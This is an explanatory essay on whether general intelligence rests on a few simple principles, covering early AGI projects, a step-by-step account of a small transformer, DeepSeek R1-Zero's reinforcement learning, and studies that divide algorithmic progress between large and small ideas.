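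The idea that an intelligent system needs a huge amount of knowledge has survived. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) agreed wholeheartedly with Lenat about that, but judged that Cyc had shown the need to go beyond logic. Some researchers still want a resource like Cyc. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), which has 32 contributors, describes such a resource as a long-standing goal that persists in AI.

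Lenat's staff had to specify this knowledge as part of Cyc's core principles, whereas in a language model most of it is learned content.

### The small projects of the 2000s

By the 2000s, ordinary computers were millions of times faster than the IBM 704, and several small groups made new attempts at general intelligence, starting from quite different theories.

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, founded Numenta in 2005 on the theory that the whole cortex runs one algorithm, as Mountcastle had proposed. Numenta's programs imitated some features of the cortex and learned to predict the next item in a sequence. Their main practical use was spotting unusual patterns in data streams, such as server readings, which is far from general intelligence. Mountcastle could still be right, since Numenta may have had the wrong algorithm, but the company's results suggest that knowing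 roughly where to look for the right algorithm is not enough to find it quickly.

The researcher Ben Goertzel took nearly the opposite approach at his company, Novamente, and in OpenCog, the open-source project that grew out of it. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he explains that OpenCog combines his own system for reasoning with probabilities with "a bunch of other AI methods". He hoped the strengths of each method would make up for the weaknesses of the others. Novamente's demonstrations included virtual dogs that learned tricks by imitation. Like Numenta, Novamente and OpenCog produced nothing close to general intelligence.

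The Singularity Institute had planned to write a small program that would improve itself, but it never built one. Its approach had changed by 2009. In a reply that year to the proposal to recreate Eurisko, Yudkowsky said he was glad that Lenat had kept the code private, because he thought a program that rewrote itself by trial and error could become powerful without remaining safe. He argued that safe self-improvement would need a precise theory of the intelligence doing the improving. By 2012 the Institute described itself as studying the safety of AGI.

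Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, told Goertzel that he would build an accurate learner out of computable approximations to Solomonoff induction and to ideal decision-making. Goertzel doubted that this was much of a guide. He said the mathematical arguments for probability theory as the one correct way to reason assume a mind with unlimited computing power. Muehlhauser answered that a real mind can still approximate an ideal, as science does. Both points are reasonable, but the Institute had no program it could use to test such an approximation.

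All these groups were small and had little computing power by later standards, so their results are weak evidence about whether their theories could have worked with more. They are somewhat better evidence about a small team's chances. If each of the three had an independent 50% chance of success, all three would fail only one time in eight. With a 20% chance each, they would all fail about half the time, and with the 2% that Carmack gave himself, 94% of the time. Great confidence in any one small team therefore looks unreasonable, but three failures are too few to show whether the true chance is closer to 20% or to 2%.

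## How simple are the systems that work today?

Unlike the projects of the 2000s, today's language models answer questions on almost any subject and write working software. Enough about them is public to see how much design went into them. Nearly all are *transformers*, a kind of neural network that eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced in 2017.

### A language model, step by step

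Karpathy's 200-line program microgpt contains a complete transformer. It trains on about 32,000 first names for a minute on a laptop, then generates new ones such as "kamon", "karai" and "vialan".

A language model reads a sequence of *tokens* and predicts the next one. In commercial models a token is usually a word or part of a word, and there are about 100,000 kinds. In microgpt there are 27, namely the letters of the alphabet and a marker for the start or end of a name. The program predicts each letter in four steps:

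1. It looks up 16 learned numbers for the current letter and 16 for the letter's position in the name, and adds the two lists together.
2. *Attention* brings in information from earlier letters. The program multiplies the 16 numbers by learned weights to get a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The query represents what the current position needs, the key represents what a position has to offer, and the value is the information that it passes on.
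3. A small *feed-forward* network of 64 neurons processes the result, one position at a time.
4. A final set of weights turns the result into 27 scores, which the program converts into probabilities.

Karpathy explains attention with the second m of "emma". Training might give this position a query for recent vowels and give the e a key that fits it. To measure the match, the program multiplies the query and the key number by number, adds up the products and scales the total. It then calculates:

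share of attention for a position = exp(match) / sum of exp(match) over all positions so far

If the e has a match of 2 and both m's have a match of 0, the e gets 79% of the attention and the m's share the rest. The current position receives a blend of the three values in those proportions. The program does this four times in parallel with different weights, so it can pick up several kinds of information at once. Large models also repeat steps 2 and 3 in a hundred or more layers.

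During training, the program compares its probabilities with the letter that really came next:

loss = −ln(probability given to the correct token)

At first the model treats all 27 tokens as about equally likely, so its loss is about ln 27, or 3.3. After training on a thousand names, its loss is around 2.37, equivalent to guessing among about 11 equally likely tokens.

The program has 4,192 weights and calculates how each one affects the loss. It records every addition and multiplication used to compute the loss, then works backwards through them, multiplying the rates of change. If the loss were a × b + a, with a = 2 and b = 3, raising a by 0.001 would raise the loss by 0.004, so the program would lower a. It adjusts every weight this way, using a refined version of the nudging formula in Nielsen's digit reader. The network takes about 35 lines of code, and the backward calculation takes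 about 40.

### From 200 lines to a commercial model

Microgpt is 200 lines long, well within Nielsen's limit of a thousand. It isn't intelligent, but Karpathy writes that none of the differences between it and a production model change the core algorithm.

| | microgpt | Large commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 32,000 names | trillions of tokens |
| Learned weights | 4,192 | hundreds of billions |
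| Numbers representing each token | 16 | more than 10,000 |
| Layers | 1 | more than 100 |
| Training | 1 minute on a laptop | months on thousands of chips |

Karpathy says "everything else is just efficiency", but the difference in efficiency is very large. By the usual rule of thumb, microgpt does roughly 3 million useful operations a second on a laptop. At that speed, training GPT-3 would take about three billion years.

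Production software divides the calculation among thousands of chips and stores numbers with fewer digits to save time. Engineers must tune the learning rate and other settings precisely, and the right values depend on the model's size and the mix of data. A mistake can waste millions of dollars of computing, so teams run many smaller experiments first. Nielsen's readers also had to tune the learning rate, but a bad choice wasted only a few minutes.

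Other engineers remove duplicates from the text, filter it for quality and decide how much to take from each subject. All this work produces an enormous set of weights. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy estimated that the best models have about a trillion weights. At two bytes each, these would take up two terabytes, about 250 million times as much space as 200 lines of code.

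A newly trained model only continues documents. To make it answer questions, developers use the same algorithm to train it further on conversations that people have selected. They then let it practise tasks and reward good results. To turn it into an *agent*, which carries out a job over many steps, they also need software that lets it run programs, open files and check its work. Karpathy thinks agents were first used for programming partly because programmers already had such tools. For example, standard software shows which lines of a program have changed, but nothing similar exists for a set of slides.

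Most of this work doesn't add to the core principles, because software that does the same calculation faster doesn't change the learning rule. The choice of data and practice tasks is harder to classify, because designers make that choice before learning starts.

### Learning from correct answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries things and a reward makes successful behaviour more likely. DeepSeek gave it mathematics and programming problems but no worked solutions. The procedure was short:

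1. The model writes a group of 16 answers to one question.
2. A simple program rewards each answer that is correct, by comparing it with the known result or running the code on test cases. There is also a reward for laying out the reasoning and the answer in the required format.
3. The training software compares each reward with the others in the group.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, with a limit on how far the model can change at once.

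The comparison in step 3 is:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

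On the 2024 AIME, a difficult contest for American high-school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each question, the score was 86.7%. The model also began to write longer answers and recheck its steps, although nobody had programmed it to. But its answers mixed languages and were often hard to read, so DeepSeek added selected examples when it trained the finished product, R1.

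R1-Zero is good evidence that a very simple rule can produce sophisticated reasoning, but only in a model that already sometimes gets the answer right. R1-Zero started from a model with 671 billion weights that had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, many of them written by people explaining things. A network with random weights and 100,000 tokens to choose from would produce a particular three-token answer about once in 10^15 attempts, so it would almost never earn a reward.

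Karpathy ran into this problem at OpenAI years earlier, when he tried to train an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He told Patel that rewards were too rare for the agent to learn from random clicking, and that people now succeed in building such agents because they start with a language model.

DeepSeek also tried its method on a smaller, 32-billion-weight model, which reached only 47% on the same contest. The same model reached 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it on answers written by R1. This suggests that the smaller model was capable of the skill but learned it less well through practice.

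### Does computing power matter more than ideas?

Richard Sutton argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that use a lot of computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge throughout the history of AI. In 1997 a chess program defeated the world champion by searching huge numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding how people understand chess. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical programs beat programs that used expert knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Go and computer vision later followed the same pattern.

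Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Building human knowledge into a system helps at first, which appeals to researchers who need results soon. But the gains eventually stop, while methods that can use more computation keep improving.

Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and says designers should therefore build in only the methods for finding and capturing that complexity. In other words, he expects the core principles to be simple and the learned content to be complicated.

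The General Problem Solver was a general method too, and a faster computer would hardly have helped it. The bitter lesson is therefore about general methods that keep improving with more computation. Sutton names two, search and learning, but people still have to invent versions that work. His examples are strong evidence against building in expert knowledge, but weaker evidence that good ideas are unimportant.

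Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a stronger view. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still believed what he wrote in a 2017 document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". According to that hypothesis, clever new techniques don't "matter very much". The seven factors that matter are the amount of computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a goal that can keep driving improvement, and two that concern keeping the numbers in the network stable.

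Amodei's evidence includes the early GPT models. GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 trained on a wide range of web pages and began to do things nobody had taught it. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, it could continue the pattern with rough estimates. He sees the same thing happening with reinforcement learning, as companies move from mathematics contests to many kinds of task. Scores there rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time, so if a tenfold increase in training adds ten points, gaining ten more takes another tenfold increase.

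This supports the claim that a few factors drive progress, but the GPT example depends as much on the breadth of the data as on computing power. Amodei's short list also includes some ideas without naming them. For example, microgpt repeatedly rescales its numbers to keep them stable, and it adds the output of each step to the input instead of replacing the input. Researchers had to invent both techniques, even though each takes only a line or two of code.

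### How much do the models borrow?

Sutton himself criticizes language models. As Patel, who had interviewed him, paraphrased his objection to Amodei, a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and computing, or specially built practice environments, to learn to use a spreadsheet. On this view, companies have to supply so much because their learning algorithm is missing something.

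Amodei answered that developers want the practice tasks to be varied enough for the model to generalise to tasks it has never seen, as GPT-2 did with house prices, not to cover every skill. But he conceded that it is a puzzle why models need so much more data than people do. Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A person who read or heard 30,000 words a day for twenty years would take in about 220 million words, about 50,000 times fewer.

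Amodei suggests, much as Zador did, that training a language model is partly like evolution and partly like human learning. But Llama 3's training text would fill tens of terabytes, while the human genome holds at most 750 megabytes. The genome summarizes the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, yet it is tens of thousands of times smaller than that text, and most of its content has nothing to do with language.

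Patel raised a related objection with Karpathy, suggesting that evolution gives us a way to find knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that training on text gives a model both facts and general procedures for solving problems, including ways of learning from examples in the text it is given. He compares the resulting model to a ghost rather than an animal, because it comes from imitating what people have put on the internet.

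If the models are imitating people, their short code is weaker evidence about how simple intelligence is, because part of the complexity comes from the text. AlphaZero is a partial answer to this objection, since it reached a superhuman level at chess without using human games. But the rules of chess determine who won, so a program can score its own games, and few subjects are like that. Reinforcement learning is reducing language models' dependence on human text, because they now learn partly from text they have written themselves, but people still choose most of the problems and decide what counts as success.

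### Reasoning without the facts

Karpathy thinks a machine could be intelligent without knowing many facts, as a person can. He wants to strip the memorised knowledge out of language models and keep the procedures for thinking and solving problems, which he calls the *cognitive core*. In a post reproduced in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, he describes it as a model with a few billion weights that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability".

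Karpathy told Patel that in 20 years a core with a billion weights might hold a productive conversation. It would recognise when it lacked a fact and look it up. He thinks today's models are much larger mainly because their training text is so poor. A typical page is more like a jumble of stock-market symbols than a newspaper article, and a model uses most of its weights to memorise such material. Patel thought the core might be far smaller than a billion weights, since small models had improved so quickly. Karpathy doubted it, because a mind that had to look up everything could hardly think.

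Facts should take up more room than reasoning, because a model can use one rule to add any numbers but has to store each company's founding year separately. Storing a year from the last 500 or so takes about 9 bits, so a million such dates would take about 9 million bits, however clever the model was. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) therefore uses the number of obscure facts a model can recall to estimate how many weights it has when its makers keep that secret.

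In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the company Goodfire tried to remove memorised material from a trained model. They separated parts of the weights by how sharply the model's error rises when those parts change. Changing a part that many tasks share should raise the average error a lot, whereas changing a part used for a single passage should hardly affect it. They removed the parts with little effect. The edited model recited less memorised text and was worse at recalling facts, but it could still find facts in a passage it was given, and its general logical reasoning survived.

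The edited model also got worse at arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues take this as evidence that models use narrow, specialised structures for mathematics as well as for facts. The boundary between knowledge and reasoning is therefore not where Karpathy's proposal suggests, and some of what looks like reasoning may be closer to a collection of special tricks.

Another test is to build a small model and see how well it reasons. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, trained a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, programming and science. On a test of 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, it scored almost as well as models more than 200 times its size.

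| Model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 76.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 78.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 81.8 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 82.5 |

VibeThinker-3B also solved 96.1% of the problems in recent programming contests that it had not seen. It still lagged behind larger models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions that demands much more knowledge. Xu and colleagues propose that reasoning with checkable answers fits into a compact core, while broad knowledge needs many weights.

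This is the best evidence so far that a cognitive core can be small, at least for mathematics and code. But the small model got much of its skill from larger ones. Xu and colleagues started with an existing language model and trained it on several solutions to each problem, all written by stronger models. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, with more emphasis on questions that it answered correctly about half the time. This reliance on larger models fits Karpathy's expectation that a good core would come from a much better and larger model.

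*HRM-Text* (2026) describes a small network that runs the same layers repeatedly and does well on mathematics tests without the usual trillions of tokens of training text. It also suggests combining such a network with a separate store of facts, but this is still only a plan.

A successful cognitive core would still be complex in some ways. Three billion weights fill about six gigabytes, eight times the size of the human genome, and nobody could write them by hand or explain what they all do. A small core would be evidence that reasoning takes up less space than knowledge, but it would not show that reasoning follows from a few principles people can state.

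### Do these models count as general intelligence?

As of late 2026, the strongest models prove new theorems and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Amodei told Patel in February that models already wrote 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic. The strongest models can also state false claims with confidence. Karpathy sees this as the same thing microgpt does when it makes up a name, since both produce whatever is plausible given their training.

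People who agree about all this can still disagree about whether the models have general intelligence. Karpathy prefers the definition he remembers from OpenAI's early years, a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a human. Most people now leave out physical work. He told Patel that this is a large concession, guessing that only 10 to 20% of the economy is work that someone could do from home. Steven Byrnes set a demanding standard in 2025, when he said language models were not AGI because none could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help. In Nielsen's appendix, a computer counts as intelligent only if it can match or exceed human thinking.

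Much of the dispute is about models' ability to learn. A model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so it doesn't remember a correction in the next conversation unless other software stores it. In 2025 Karpathy named the ability to keep learning as one of the main things missing from agents, and he expected the problems with agents to take about a decade to solve. Amodei places more importance on what models can learn within a single conversation, which may be a million tokens long. Patel calculated that one version of Llama 3 keeps about 35 million times as much information per token from the text it is given in a conversation as from its training text. That helps explain why models can adapt so well during a conversation, but they lose this information when the conversation ends.

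Amodei is also less certain about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a fundamental scientific discovery. He has seen skills spread from tasks that are easy to check to tasks that aren't, and he is almost sure this will continue. If it doesn't, R1-Zero's simple recipe will work for mathematics and programming but not for thinking in general.

If today's models already count as generally intelligent, Nielsen was wrong to doubt that an easily described network could be enough. The core principles would then fit into a few hundred lines, although a small team would still need a giant data centre to use them. If the models don't count, their short code shows only that a simple program can absorb and extend a great deal of human knowledge. Something would still be missing, and the gap between 11 trillion words and 220 million suggests that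 part of it is a better way to learn. We can't tell from the design of a transformer whether that would take one more idea or many.

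## Has progress come from a few large ideas or many small ones?

Past progress in language models is some guide to how many ideas the next advance will take. If a few large ideas produced most of that progress, one more might make a big difference, but if it came mostly from thousands of small improvements, reaching general intelligence will probably take thousands more. Researchers have tried to measure how much each idea contributed by estimating how much computation it saved.

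Their unit is the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a better method cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. If an old method needs 600 million FLOP to reach a certain score and a new one needs 200 million, the new method has a gain of 3. A further improvement with a gain of 2 would reduce the compute to 100 million FLOP, for a total gain of 6. Gains multiply like this as long as the improvements don't interfere with one another.

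### A 22,000-fold gain

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, gathered results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and some tests of their own. About 231 of the models, published between 2012 and 2023, had all the details they needed. They started from a formula for a model's loss, or prediction error:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

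Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and the other letters are constants. To represent better methods, Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grew at a steady yearly rate, as if later models had more weights and more text than they did. They then fitted the growth rates to the data.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, this trend gives a roughly 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, though later authors usually quote that figure for the whole period from 2012. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so added compute contributed more than better methods did.

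Ho and colleagues warned that they had not observed a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one, in their data. Whitfill (2025) pointed out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that laboratories choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their methods are, so statistical estimates can attribute the effect of one to the other. His rough first estimate was that the yearly rate of progress might be nine times too high, which would reduce the total gain from 22,000-fold to about threefold. He also showed that the rate could instead be too low.

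The 22,000-fold figure seems to be evidence that progress came from many small ideas. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the most famous idea of the period, contributed a 7.2-fold gain, which is only about a fifth of the total when measured in doublings.

### Putting the old parts back

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the rest. They built a small transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That loss corresponds to the uncertainty of guessing among about 200 equally likely tokens.

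| Modern component | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adjusts the size of the nudge for each weight | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a different output function for the neurons | 1.17 |
| A newer schedule for changing the learning rate | less than 1.05 |

Multiplying even these modest gains together overstates their total effect. When Gundlach and colleagues put four old components back at once, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the actual loss was 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a real Model T because the engine doesn't suit the other parts, so someone who tested only this hybrid would give the modern engine too much credit.

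All the improvements they tested, including the move to transformers from an older kind of network, together gave a 7.9-fold gain. They multiplied this by published estimates of 2 for *mixture-of-experts* designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. The result was about 76, still 290 times too small.

### An advantage that grows

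The older network was the LSTM, the type that Schmidhuber helped develop. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a transformer can look back at earlier tokens directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

loss − 1.9 = A × compute^(−α)

The 1.9 is the error a perfect model would still make, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore removed about 19% of the transformer's avoidable error but only 14% of the LSTM's.

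This small difference has a large effect as compute grows. Dividing 0.093 by 0.067 gives 1.39, so whenever the transformer gets 10 times as much compute, the LSTM needs about 24 times as much to match it. The transformer's gain grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. It was about 8 at 10^15 FLOP, so it would be roughly 4,000 at 10^22 FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues call an improvement like this *scale-dependent*, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain grows with training compute. Most of the newer components in the table appear to give about the same gain at any scale, because a transformer with old components had nearly the same exponent (0.089) as a modern one.

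Scale dependence also helps explain the low estimate of 7.2. Ho and colleagues assumed that the transformer reduced the error by the same percentage at every scale. Any benefit that grew with compute would then have looked like general progress over time, because compute was rising every year.

### A bigger model or more text?

The other scale-dependent improvement was a better way to divide a fixed amount of training compute between model size and training text. Doubling the size of the model means halving the amount of text.

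In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to train a bigger model. By their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that weights and text should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute would mean about 3.2 times as much of each, with roughly 20 tokens of text for every weight.

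They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla, which gave the new rule its name. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the result: with 70 billion weights, Chinchilla outperformed the 280-billion-weight Gopher, which had used the same compute but only about a quarter of the text. The formula that Hoffmann's team fitted gives the reason:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

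Gopher trained on about 300 billion tokens. Its limited number of weights adds 0.05 to its loss, and its limited training text adds 0.25. For Chinchilla, which trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the same two limits add 0.08 and 0.16. Gopher had too many weights for the amount of text it was trained on.

The mistake wasted little compute in small training runs but much more in large ones. Under the equations that Gundlach and colleagues use, following Kaplan's rule takes about a fifth more compute than the corrected rule at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 times as much at 1.3 × 10^22, and about 18 times as much at 10^24. The correction came when training runs were becoming large enough for it to matter, and it took many expensive runs to discover. It is hard to call the correction a large idea, since it was a better measurement of two exponents.

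### Dividing up the credit

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as the typical budget for a leading model in 2023. They estimated a total gain of about 3,360. The 22,000 figure is 6.5 times as large.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
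| Everything else | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |

The shares are based on the number of doublings in each factor (its base-2 logarithm) because the factors multiply. Subtraction would give shares that depend on the order in which the factors are applied. If the transformer comes first, efficiency goes from 1 to 352, then to about 1,300 with the new rule and 3,390 with everything else (the total is slightly off because the factors are rounded). Everything else then seems to contribute more than 60% of the increase. If the transformer comes last, efficiency goes from 1 to 2.6, then 9.6, then 3,390, and the transformer seems to contribute more than 99%. Each factor has the same number of doublings in either order.

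On this accounting, one change of architecture produced nearly three-quarters of the progress. That would suggest that a few large ideas matter most, but there are several reasons not to rely too heavily on the accounting.

### Models with 29 million weights

The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had about 29 million weights, and GPT-3 had thousands of times as many. Anson Ho, who led the earlier study, largely accepts that scale dependence is important, but he objects in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the result requires "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude".

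Small errors in the exponents grow over such a long extrapolation. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, while keeping the measured results at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The shares are less sensitive to these errors. If the factor of 2.6 from everything else stayed the same, it would account for only about 15% of even the lowest total, measured on a log scale.

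Their compute budget for 2023 is also low, since GPT-3 had already used more than twenty times as much in 2020. If the curves hold at larger scales, the scale-dependent share was even larger for the biggest models.

A more serious concern is that the comparison may have been unfair to the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues used a generic single-layer version of the kind available in 2012, and they admit that more thorough tuning at each size might have improved it. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a study of 64 larger models, warns that differences between architectures can almost disappear at 1.3 billion weights once all the models are carefully tuned. Some of the transformer's measured advantage could likewise come from better tuning, although a difference that kept widening over several orders of magnitude would be hard to explain that way.

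*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with a modernised LSTM in 672 training runs, on models of up to 7 billion weights. The modernised LSTM had a lower loss for the same compute throughout. Some of the researchers work at NXAI, which is developing it, so they had an interest in the result. If they are right, the transformer was not the only way to get most of the 352-fold gain. The modernised LSTM still summarises text as it goes, but it can process training text in parallel, and it alternates its memory layers with feed-forward layers as a transformer does.

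The transformer was itself a combination of ideas. Researchers had been using attention in translation programs since 2014, and adding each step's output to its input came from image recognition in 2015. "Attention Is All You Need" showed that attention could replace the LSTM's running summary. That was a real insight, but the 352 figure measures the effect of all these parts together, and nobody has divided it among them.

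### Progress compared with what?

The comparison with LSTMs also affects how steady progress looks. Suppose a company adopts transformers in 2018 and then only increases its compute. Its methods seem to improve every year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute, but they don't improve at all relative to the 2018 transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts models. As compute rises, the gain of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2, assuming that this advantage is the same at every scale.

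That assumption may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one estimate of a sevenfold gain from mixture-of-experts at 10^22 FLOP and another of a twentyfold gain at 10^20, and in both the gain grows with compute. The estimates don't agree well, but either would move mixture-of-experts from the "everything else" row to the list of large ideas.

### The work that the experiments left out

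Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effects of better data and better use of data separately. Ho and colleagues could not separate the two, and Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on training data. Patel and Han took a published model design and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different pairings of design and text, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

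At 10^19 FLOP, the newer text gave a 12-fold gain and the newer designs a 3.7-fold gain. Measured in doublings, about two-thirds of the progress came from data. The two gains overlapped, however. Patel and Han's figure for both together, 1.57-fold a year, comes to about 15-fold over six years, less than the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give.

The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on far more of the web, and its makers trained a program to pick the pages most likely to improve a model. This sort of progress comes from much sorting, filtering and testing, with no single idea comparable to the transformer. But Patel and Han point out that small models need carefully chosen text more than large ones do, so data may account for less of the progress in the biggest models.

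Small improvements can add up to a lot even without a new large idea. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, notes that training GPT-2, a transformer from 2019, cost about $43,000, whereas Karpathy's nanochat program reached the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a roughly 600-fold drop. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, more efficient use of the chips for 2.5 and better data for 8. By his estimate, the last three together cut the cost by a factor of 100, with no change of architecture as large as the move from LSTMs to transformers.

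Compute-equivalent gain does not capture the value of many small ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, lists the separate innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Many are ways to divide training among thousands of chips, and some do exactly the same mathematics as before, only faster. Such methods save no operations, so each has a gain of 1. Without them, the largest training runs would be impractical, and nobody could get the gains that appear only at that scale. Patel and Han think most work on model design after 2019 contributed mainly by making this scale practical.

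Both earlier studies also leave out everything that happens after a model learns to predict text, including the reinforcement learning that taught R1-Zero to reason. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. Forethought suspects that this kind of training is scale-dependent too, because it has to start from a capable model, but says that no experiment has settled the question.

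Estimates of the total rate of progress vary with how much of this work they include.

| Source | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Model design and data, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Mostly model design, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | All progress in predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.8 |
| Epoch AI | All training, including reasoning | 10 (probably 2 to 50) |

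The last figure is Anson Ho's best guess, and he says it might change from day to day. He finds it hard to explain by new algorithms alone. At tenfold a year, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would imply a gain of about a millionfold, yet the two designs are not that different. His explanation is that better data produced much of the gain, and that a handful of scale-dependent ideas became more valuable as compute grew. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure progress from test scores instead, but they had too few models to check whether the gains depended on scale.

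The evidence suggests that progress has come from both large ideas and small ones. For predicting text, the move from LSTMs to transformers probably helped more than all other design changes combined. Since then, much of the progress in what models can do has come from many smaller improvements in data, engineering and further training. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers may be another large idea, but nobody has yet measured its contribution in the same way.

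### Large ideas that need large computers

Even the large ideas depend on computing power for much of their value. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, all the progress in methods might have improved efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement Moore's law would give in ten years. A developer with a million times as much compute would have gained thousands of times over from the same published ideas, so progress in methods has favoured those with the most compute.

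Good ideas may not always need large training runs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that past progress favoured large runs, but suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit them because compute was growing. Somebody who expects a budget ten times larger next year has little reason to look for a method that works best on a small one. If budgets stopped growing, the same researchers might start to find ideas that make better use of small runs, as some university laboratories already do.

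## How many people did past breakthroughs take?

The largest training runs have gained the most from recent ideas, but many of those ideas came from a handful of people. The author lists of nine well-known papers give a rough idea of how many people were involved. Most of the systems in the papers ran on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games that also suit the arithmetic of neural networks.

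| Year | Breakthrough | Authors | Institution | Hardware | Borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Backpropagation, the backward calculation that trains neural networks | 3 | UC San Diego, Carnegie Mellon | Ordinary computer | Earlier neural networks, calculus |
| 1997 | LSTM | 2 | Technical University of Munich, IDSIA | Ordinary computer | Backpropagation |
| 2012 | AlexNet, which recognises images | 3 | University of Toronto | 2 gaming GPUs | ImageNet photographs, older network design |
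| 2013 | Deep Q-learning, which learns video games from the screen | 7 | DeepMind | GPU, model not named | Q-learning, AlexNet's code, an Atari test-bed |
| 2016 | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 20 | Google DeepMind, Google | 50 GPUs to train, up to 176 to play | Tree search, records of human games |
| 2017 | Transformer | 8 | Google, University of Toronto | 8 data-centre GPUs | Attention |
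| 2018 | GPT-1 | 4 | OpenAI | 8 GPUs | Transformer |
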